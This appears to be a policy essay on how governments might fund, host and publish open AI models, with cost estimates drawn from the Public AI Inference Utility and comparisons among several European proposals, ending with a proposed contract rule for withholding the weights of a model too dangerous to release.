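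Alibaba stopped giving away computing time, which cost it money with every request, but kept giving away files such as model weights. Its programming tool, Qwen Code, sends requests to a model, and Alibaba used to answer a limited number of them for free. Notices from the Qwen team show that the allowance fell from 1,000 requests a day to 100 on 13 April 2026 and ended two days later. InventiveHQ, a company blog, quotes the stated reason as "to better manage the free tier usage and costs". The tool remained open source, and people could connect it to another host or to a Qwen model on their own computer.

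Commercial users may soon have to pay for the files too. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan to charge large commercial users a share of their revenue from the next open-weight Qwen, even if they run it in their own data centres. Such users had generally paid nothing until then. Four days before that report, Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026).

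### What Switzerland and the EU pay for

A government can pay F without expecting to recover it from users. Switzerland has done this mostly with computing time. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the first contribution, in December 2023, at more than 10 million GPU-hours. The ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL, added 20 million Swiss francs, just over two francs per resident. EPFL's announcement of Apertus, by Melissa Anchisi and Florian Meyer, also names Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecommunications company, as a contributor. Swisscom offers Apertus to its business customers, so a host has contributed to the cost of making the model it sells.

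The money was for other projects as well as Apertus. The initiative has ten areas of work, half of them on models for particular fields, and it planned to give out another 10 to 20 million GPU-hours in 2026. Large projects that win computing time in its open calls get it for one year, and small ones for six months. Grants this short suit experiments better than a public model like Apertus, because its team has promised new weights at least twice a year and organisations such as the canton of Ticino are starting to rely on it. The core team may have firmer support than the outside projects, but it still depends on institutions that have many other uses for the same computers.

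OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Split equally among 20 partners, the budget would give each about €600,000 a year, enough for a small team. The project received most of its computing time through a separate grant on public supercomputers. Its stated goals are models, datasets, tests and tools for others to build on, and do not include a public chat service.

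Both programmes therefore pay to make models and leave others to pay for running them. Supercomputing centres can't easily host the models, because they are set up to run large jobs for researchers who have applied in advance, and most have no staff to keep a public website working overnight.

Parliaments also tend to approve spending one year at a time, and no parliament can bind the next one. This matters more for a model than for a bridge, which people can keep using if the money stops after it opens. A hosted model stops working as soon as nobody pays for the computers, and even a downloaded model slowly falls behind newer ones.

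### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility is a non-profit that has tried to keep public models running once they are made. It opened alongside Apertus in September 2025, and anyone can use its chat page. Its lead maintainer, Joshua Tan, is also the first author of Tan et al., which presents the Utility as an example of public AI, so the paper's case for public money is partly a case for funding his own organisation.

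Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes a service that started with two models, Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. National institutions and companies donate the computer clusters, and software sends each request to one of them. The service has web search and a separate system prompt for each country, and Public AI plans to let communities decide what their prompt contains. By default, the service doesn't share people's conversations or use them for training.

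Donated computing time and advertising support the free service. The organisation hopes that states and institutions will eventually contribute. It also plans "Plus" and "Pro" tiers for people who want more, and would like to let some users contribute data instead of money, much as volunteers contribute to Wikipedia.

Each of these funding sources has a weakness. Donors can stop giving. Advertisers usually pay more when they know what people are asking about, but the privacy promise makes it difficult to give them that information. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that people who don't pay for a service are often the product. Paid tiers are more dependable, but people willing to pay for a chatbot are likely to want a stronger one than Apertus.

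Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, provided about $124,000 in credits for the launch. The credits were to cover three months of three servers in Zurich, each with eight A100 GPUs (24 in total), running the 70-billion-weight Apertus and a copy of the smaller version. To decide how many GPUs it needed, the team looked at Meta's launch of Llama 3, which by the team's account had about 5,000 simultaneous users at its peak. It took half of that, 2,500, as a realistic target.

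Traffic grew faster than the team expected, but the AWS credits lasted far longer than projected. The team attributes this to efficient batching (running many requests through the model together), the use of Intel machines and careful routing. Donated computers at Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany also handled a significant share of requests, so the credits never covered the whole service.

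When the three months ended, the Utility began to add Intel processors, which are a cheaper way to run models of around 8 billion weights. These processors have since hosted the smaller Apertus model, EuroLLM and models from Spain's ALIA project. They kept the service going, but they are a poor replacement for the GPUs that ran the 70-billion-weight model.

### What a national service would cost

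Twenty-four GPUs running for three months provide about 52,000 GPU-hours, so the AWS credits come to about $2.40 per GPU-hour. If 2,500 people were using the service at once, it cost about $16.50 per person per month.

Suppose Switzerland wanted enough capacity for 90,000 simultaneous users, or 1% of its population. It would need 36 times as many GPUs, or 864, and would pay about $18 million a year. That capacity would serve far more than 90,000 people, because they would not all be online at once. If each person used the service for 15 minutes a day, and the busiest moment of a 15-hour day was twice as busy as the average, about 2.7 million people could use it daily, at a cost of less than $7 per person per year.

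This estimate rests on a design target of 2,500 users, not a count of users. At that target, each eight-GPU server in Zurich would have had about 830 users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* allows a rough check of whether that was realistic. Its eight-GPU server produced around 5,000 tokens a second in total, so if 830 people had asked it for answers at once, each would have received six tokens a second, which is close to reading speed. Most people with a chat page open are reading or typing, so they would usually get more. The models and chips were different, but 2,500 users seems plausible if the answers are short.

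The $18 million also excludes salaries, security, user support and the cost of making the model. AWS engineers helped the team for free at the launch, and a national provider would have to pay people to do that work.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam. The first, from January 2025, cost 30 cents a question, and the second, released less than 18 months later, cost 0.04 cents.

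Reasoning has the opposite effect. Apertus 1.0 answered directly, but many newer models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. On the Beam server, with 830 people waiting, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight minutes. The table shows how much the estimate changes if the average answer, including reasoning, grows from 500 to 10,000 tokens.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of 90,000 simultaneous users |
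|---|---|
| The Utility's launch figures | $18 million |
| Same performance a year later, at Epoch AI's rate | $1.4 million |
| Answers 20 times as long, at the old price | $360 million |
| Answers 20 times as long, a year later | $28 million |

The last row is the roughest, because Epoch AI's costs already include whatever reasoning a model does. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, not to the average price of AI. A public provider's users will want a better model next year, so the provider's bill may not fall at all.

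The provider also doesn't get the full saving by waiting. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing, so most of the saving must come from better models and software. A provider that runs the same weights on newer chips gets only the smaller part, and has to change models to get the rest. Changing costs little if it can download a good model, but a provider that insists on its own has to pay F again.

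### Public budgets beside company spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). The total is up to about $740 billion, a rate at which the four companies would spend $18 million in about 13 minutes.

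The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies are buying equipment that will last for years and serve customers worldwide, and some of the money goes to things other than AI. But a public service looks affordable even at a larger scale. Serving 1% of Americans at once, or 3.4 million people, would cost about $670 million a year by the Utility's figures, less than a thousandth of what the four companies spend.

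A small country can also afford to train a modest model. At $2.40 each, the first 10 million Swiss GPU-hours would be worth $24 million, or somewhat more because the Swiss machine has newer chips than those the Utility rented. A frontier-level model would be harder to afford, because a government would have to bid against companies that are spending $740 billion, and do so again for every new generation.

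### Inefficiency, capture and subsidies without an end

The main objection to public spending is that governments have a long history of badly managed technology projects. Bureaucracies move slowly and have trouble attracting talent, and special interests can capture them. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern.

Besides citing the usual examples of successful public science, supporters of public AI respond to concerns about money in two ways. They ask governments to get more public benefit from what they already spend on AI, for instance when they buy it for their own staff, rather than take funds from other priorities. They also say that public AI doesn't require a government agency, since public money could support existing non-profits or an "Airbus for AI" in which several countries each run a public utility and work together.

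The point about existing spending is the stronger of the two. Suppose a government pays $20 a month for each of 100,000 civil servants to use a private chatbot, or $24 million a year. By the Utility's figures, enough capacity for 10,000 of them to use a publicly hosted model at once would cost about $2 million, which would leave plenty to pay engineers. Staff would get a weaker model if the government ran Apertus, while something like Kimi K3 would need more expensive hardware. Still, the government could try a public host in one ministry first, and it would already have a private price for comparison.

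Paying non-profits avoids some bureaucracy, but it doesn't prevent capture by suppliers. The Utility shows how capture can start. Each conversation that AWS's servers handled carried the line "Served from Zurich on AWS infrastructure". When AWS held an event in Zurich, the team moved most of its traffic there so that the company's engineers could show off the cluster. This harmed nobody, and thanking a donor is normal. But a supplier that provides free computers for a year is well placed to win the contract when the state starts paying, particularly if switching suppliers would mean rebuilding the system.

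An open-ended subsidy is, in my judgement of the sums above, a greater danger than waste in any one year.

A free service's costs rise as it gains users, without the added revenue a company would get. Its managers have to ask for more funding or ration the service, and people who are used to the service will support the request for funding. Managers face the same choice on a larger scale with each new model, since they can always argue correctly that the old one has fallen behind.

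A legislature can limit spending by fixing the hosting budget and letting the provider set quotas within it. Higher demand would then lead to queues instead of an automatic budget increase. Before paying for each new model, the legislature could also ask for a comparison with the best open-weight model available for download. Coase's question would remain, because users of a free service don't show what it is worth to them. Charging heavy users close to the running cost would provide some evidence of that value.

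### A legislature halves the budget in year three

Suppose a country of nine million people sets up a provider with $50 million a year. It spends $18 million on hosting, $12 million on staff and $20 million on developing a successor to its first model. The successor will cost $60 million and is due at the end of year three. After two years, the provider has spent $40 million on data and experiments for the successor. Then a new majority cuts the annual budget to $25 million.

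Hosting and staff alone cost $30 million, so cancelling the successor is not enough. The provider could cancel it and also save $5 million by lowering everyone's daily quota. Users would notice little at first, since the old model would work as well as before. In year four or five, people would compare it with newer models and begin to leave, and the legislature could then cite falling use as a reason for another cut.

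If the provider protected the successor's budget instead, it would have $5 million left for everything else, and would have to close the service and dismiss most of the people who know how to train the model. Halving every item would be no better, because the final training run needs the full $20 million. With $10 million, the team could finish only a smaller model than planned.

The provider's best choice is probably to stop training and host a model someone else has published. Even if running costs had fallen by only half since year one, hosting would cost $9 million and staff $12 million, which fits within $25 million. The provider would need to read the licence carefully. Kimi K3's terms, for example, depend on the revenue of the host and its affiliates, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a free service owned by a government that collects billions in taxes. The provider would also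 give up its independence from private developers, and perhaps its support for a small national language.

Restoring the money in year five wouldn't revive the project, because the trained staff would have found other jobs and the experiments would be two years out of date. The legislature would have wasted much of the $40 million, more than the $25 million it saved in year three. It could have avoided this by setting aside the full $60 million before training began, as it might for a bridge, and voting each year only on the hosting budget.

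## Combining public funding, public hosting and open weights

A government could pursue both public ownership and open-weight release, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. A public provider that loses half its budget can keep operating if someone else publishes good weights, and published weights reach most people only if someone hosts them.

### Four principles for open models

Tan and colleagues think it has to. Their thesis is that open-source AI, as developers practise it now, will not give everyone access, and that open models need public institutions to pay for them, run them and answer for them. They propose four principles:

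1. *Public support:* public money pays for data, post-training and inference as well as pre-training.
2. *Public access:* researchers, civic groups and local communities can build on, adapt and use competitive models.
3. *Public accountability:* institutions that answer to the public host and maintain the models.
4. *Private commitments:* governments encourage or require companies to commit themselves on openness, safety and community control.

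The fourth is the vaguest, because Tan and colleagues don't specify what a company would have to promise or what it would get in return. The Manhattan Institute's bargain, in which laboratories get antitrust protection if they regularly release open models, would be one way to specify both.

Public supercomputers have already helped developers outside government. The BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open language model, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. LAION also used public supercomputers, and Tan and colleagues report that open image and sound models like LAION's matched or beat similar closed ones when they came out. This is good evidence for public computing, but those models were far smaller than the language models of 2026.

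Tan and colleagues also argue that a public host could collect feedback from programmers and share it with every open developer. Many open-source programmers use closed coding agents through a subscription, because paying per request through an open tool costs several times as much. Their corrections and explanations go to the company, which can learn from them. A public host would need users' consent to collect this feedback, though, and a service that promises privacy by default will collect much less of it than a company does.

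### A fully open model near the frontier

Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open "capstone model" stays at or near the frontier, with democratic governance and secure funding for inference. They also warn against racing the commercial laboratories and admit that a public model could soon be obsolete. These positions are hard to reconcile, since staying near the frontier means keeping up with companies that are racing. The cost of such a model depends on how far behind the frontier it can be and still count as "near".

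Keeping up with the leaders would be expensive. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate that competitive computing would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That is at least 800 times OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget, and the cost per year would equal most of the EU's annual spending on Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The estimate dates from 2024, when Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple together spent about $218 billion on physical infrastructure. The biggest spenders planned to spend more than three times that amount in 2026.

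A model that matched the leading models of a year or two ago would cost less. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, needed around 100,000 GPUs across two training runs. If the runs took three months in total, they would cost about $520 million at the $2.40 per GPU-hour that the Inference Utility's credits covered. If experiments and failed runs made up as large a share of the project as they did for Olmo 3, the total would be nearly $3 billion. This is a rough estimate, and the money would have to be spent again for the next generation of models.

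Tarkowski and Sieker hope for a cheaper approach, citing DeepSeek and K2 Think as evidence that distillation can produce capable models with modest resources. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. A public body can hardly ignore such terms, so it would have to distill open models instead, and its own model would probably be less capable than those.

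No European programme is clearly on course to combine public funding, public hosting and open weights. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge split €1 million and eight million computing hours among four companies. In return, they had to release a model under a licence for non-commercial use or merely publish their research findings.

Its successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is more ambitious. The winning consortium, EUROPA, plans an open model of more than 400 billion weights that covers all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The chief executive of Domyn, the Italian company leading the consortium, promised in June 2026 to release a fully open model within a year (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

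The Commission describes 400 billion weights as "a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems", but Kimi K3 already has seven times as many. The computing time also looks limited. EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5% of its capacity for a year. When Juijn and colleagues counted, the network had about 32,000 AI chips, so 2.5% would be 800 chips, or 7 million chip-hours, less than the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5. The network has grown since, so EUROPA should get more, but probably not enough to match the best open-weight models of 2027.

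The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI processors. One of these could train a model on the scale of GPT-5, but Tarkowski and Sieker recommend running them for many smaller clients, because Mistral is the only European company that could keep one busy. This makes sense for the owners, but it is hard to reconcile with the same brief's call for public models near the frontier. A training run needs most of the chips at once, and other users disrupted the Apertus team's training.

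Sieker and colleagues say that meeting open-source standards matters more than where a model comes from, so European governments could take the easier route of supporting one that already exists. K2-Horizon is fully open and nearly as large as the model the Commission asked for. But no electorate has a say over the Abu Dhabi university that built it, so it would fail the test of democratic governance.

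### Public computers for outside builders

The most common way to combine the two proposals is to lend public computers to an outside builder. An American non-profit, for example, trained the first OLMo partly on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. Anyone can be the builder, and the model is made public if the contract requires it.

With public funding alone, nobody has to host the finished model, and the public may lose what it paid for if someone buys the builder. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Silo, a Finnish company that had used public supercomputers before the American chip maker AMD bought it. A funder can't prevent every sale, but it can require the builder to publish the weights, data and code before the grant ends.

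### Public hosts for company models

A state can also host a company's open-weight model without training one itself. The state then controls the computers, logs and rules of use. Some governments already treat where a model runs as more important than who made it. Marchandon reports that Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of DeepSeek's models but allow people to run them locally.

Hosting existing open models publicly is the cheapest design and the quickest to start. Tan, Jackson and colleagues want to build a new laboratory, but they advise it to begin by creating demand for such models, because plenty are already good enough. However, the host depends on companies for every new model and has to accept their licences.

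### A shared laboratory

Several countries could build the successor together. The best-known proposals are named after Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose an "Airbus for AI" for countries such as Canada, Japan, Spain and Switzerland. Each would contribute an existing laboratory or company. The joint enterprise would pre-train the model and offer a single programming interface. National members would then adapt the model to their own languages, run it in local data centres and deal with the public. The enterprise would be partly publicly and partly privately owned.

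The proposal has some useful safeguards. Tan, Jackson and colleagues would start with a few laboratories, refuse permanent national quotas and plan in advance how to shut the enterprise down if it fails. They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. That product could test whether anyone wants the service, but it would show little about whether the members can train a frontier model.

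The comparison with Airbus does not extend to funding. Airbus charges airlines for its aircraft, whereas the proposed laboratory would give away its most expensive product, the base models, which an article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes as open source and freely available. The national members could earn money from hosting, but they would have to pass some of it on to the laboratory, and any of them could save money by downloading the model and paying nothing. Governments would probably have to cover the cost of training through fixed contributions.

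Juijn and colleagues' CERN for AI would be larger and more centralised, with one site for researchers and up to five for computers. *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, gives member countries ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would check the laboratory's work, and one of them would be responsible for keeping it to its mission. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some income from licences and renting out computers.

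The two proposals differ on whether it is worth starting small. Juijn and colleagues expect most users to choose the best product, so a cheap laboratory with inferior models might achieve almost nothing. Apertus is a partial counterexample, since people use it for translation and Romansh despite its weaknesses. The argument for starting large is much stronger for agents that write software.

CERN for AI also leaves a gap in access. Companies would get hosted access to closed models and turn them into products, so ordinary people would use a publicly funded model mainly through private firms. Neither laboratory exists yet. A viewpoint in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, criticizes the Commission for borrowing such terms for initiatives that fall far short of them.

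### Current AI's chatbot

Current AI, a partnership of governments, philanthropies and companies, has gone further towards offering a service. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. In August 2026 it released Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Joshua Tan, first author of both Tan papers, is affiliated with the partnership.

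EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes how Current AI and outside contributors built the chatbot, Alpha Chat, in seven weeks from open-source parts. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and can show which tools it is using during a conversation.

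Public universities built Apertus, but EPFL states that Current AI and its partners operate the chatbot, Alpha Chat, and that EPFL does not manage its deployment or user data. Someone who gets a harmful answer therefore has to complain to a partnership that no single parliament oversees. Alpha Chat also inherits Apertus's weaknesses with facts and reasoning. The prototype shows that a decent chat page can be built quickly and that the model and permanent funding are the hard parts. If Current AI raised the full $2.5 billion and spent it all on hosting, the Utility's figures suggest that it could serve about 2.5 million people at once.

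### Regulating companies or buying access from them

A government may not need a public model, since it could regulate private providers instead. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) presented public AI as an alternative to regulation and to open-source AI, and suggested that it could resemble a national health service or a library. Tan and colleagues now treat public AI as a complement to both. They accept that regulation is essential but say it does little to guarantee access.

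That is true of most AI laws, but utility law goes further. Many countries require electricity companies to serve every household in their area at an approved price. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt position paper, counts "public utility-style regulation" as one of the two parts of public AI, according to Lockwood's notes. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to offer a basic service at a capped price and to give notice before withdrawing a model. This would cost taxpayers very little and cover the strongest models.

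Regulation would work best in the companies' home country. OpenAI could stop serving a small country whose terms it disliked, whereas an electricity company can't take its power lines elsewhere. A foreign regulator also couldn't have stopped the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models.

The state could also buy access for its residents. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues for this in *Import Imperatives*. He says middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with some international influence, are extremely unlikely to build frontier AI because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent. He thinks they should negotiate good import deals instead. In *The Moonshot* he calls sovereign projects that don't compete at the frontier "sovereignty theatre". The results so far largely support him on capability, but the phrase is unfair to projects with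 narrower aims, such as translating Romansh.

The table compares yearly costs for a country of nine million people. The cost of bought access is based on a $20 monthly subscription for each of the 2.7 million daily users in the earlier hosting estimate. The last row shows the country's share of the cost of CERN for AI if the country were in the EU and the cost were split by population.

| Approach | Rough yearly public cost | What the state controls | What model people get |
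|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate companies | A regulator's budget | Price and conditions of service, while the company stays | The strongest on sale |
| Buy access | $650 million at full price | Whatever the contract covers, until it ends | The strongest on sale |
| Host an open-weight model | $18 million for a modest model; much more for one like Kimi K3 | Computers, logs, rules and the choice of version | At best, a few months behind |
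| Join a shared laboratory | About €220 million, without hosting | A vote on the next model as well | Unknown |

A government would negotiate a discount on the subscriptions, and it could pay for actual use instead. Buying access for everyone is still expensive, and the country keeps nothing when the contract ends, although it gets much better models in the meantime. A reasonable compromise would be to buy frontier access for the hospitals, laboratories and agencies that need it, and host an open-weight model for everybody else. The public host would also give the government a fallback when it renegotiates. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes a similar middle position, warning against both dependence on American or Chinese AI and trying to do everything at home.

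### When the public model is too dangerous to publish

Public funding, public hosting and open weights work well together as long as the model is safe to publish. Suppose four governments spend €3 billion on a model and promise to release the weights. Before release, testers remove its safeguards and find that it gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen, which no model already available for download can do. The governments can either release the weights as promised or host the model and keep the weights secret.

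People who favour publishing would first argue that the promise of an open model should be kept, because taxpayers paid for one and universities and companies planned around it. Tarkowski and Sieker want Europe's public models to be "permanently open", because otherwise the public pays for a new dependency. People who favour publishing would also argue that a closed model would give a few governments sole control of a dangerous ability, and that officials could exaggerate the danger to keep a national advantage. Foreign users and people who distrust the host would lose access altogether.

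People who favour hosting would reply that the governments can release the weights later but can never take them back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Leicht says that an open model a few months behind the frontier puts defenders "on a clock", since everyone will soon have whatever the leading laboratories have just discovered. He also doubts that the United States would accept a project that undercut its companies in this way.

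In this case the governments should host the model instead of releasing its weights. Most people would have used it through a chat page anyway, and the rural clinic with a bad connection needs a much smaller model. Researchers could still study its internal workings on shared computers, as they do at the National Deep Inference Fabric. Most of the losses could be reversed, whereas the release of a pathogen by someone who had downloaded the weights could not.

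By the marginal-risk test, the answer would change if a company had already published a comparable model.

### A rule written before training starts

Once the governments have spent €3 billion, nobody involved will judge the danger impartially, so they should agree on the rule first. Juijn and colleagues go part of the way. Their laboratory would do most of its work openly and move any model that passed a risk threshold into a closed section with stronger security. But the laboratory would develop those thresholds itself, which gives the builder too much influence over the decision. A founding treaty or grant contract could instead contain five terms:

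1. The builder publishes the weights unless the model fails tests named in the contract, with the failing scores stated.
2. Testers who answer to neither the builder nor its ministry run those tests, including on a version trained not to refuse.
3. If the model fails, public bodies in at least two member countries host it, and the builder gets no exclusive right to sell it.
4. The builder publishes a reduced version, without the dangerous knowledge, if that version passes.
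5. The closure ends after six months unless the testers renew it and publish their reasons.

The time limit requires officials to keep justifying secrecy. Six months might be long enough for a model with a hacking ability, if software owners used the time to fix flaws in their software. The testers might keep renewing a closure for years if the concern were biological weapons. They should also reconsider a closure when a comparable model appears elsewhere, but they should not treat every rival's release as automatic permission, or the total risk will gradually increase.

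The ban on exclusive sales matters most when a private company leads the project. If the Commission blocked the release of a dangerous EUROPA model and the contract did not cover that case, Domyn could become the only seller of a frontier model trained on public machines.

A contract cannot settle which scores are too high while experts still disagree, and the governments could always agree to amend the rule. But they would have to amend it openly, and the smaller members could refuse.

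The third term also needs funding. Most programmes pay for training and rely on publication to give people access, so a model that failed its tests would remain on a public supercomputer with nobody to serve it. Before training starts, the governments should set aside enough money to host the model for several years. At the Utility's prices, even ten times the $18 million a year estimated for Switzerland would be 6% of what they had spent on the model.
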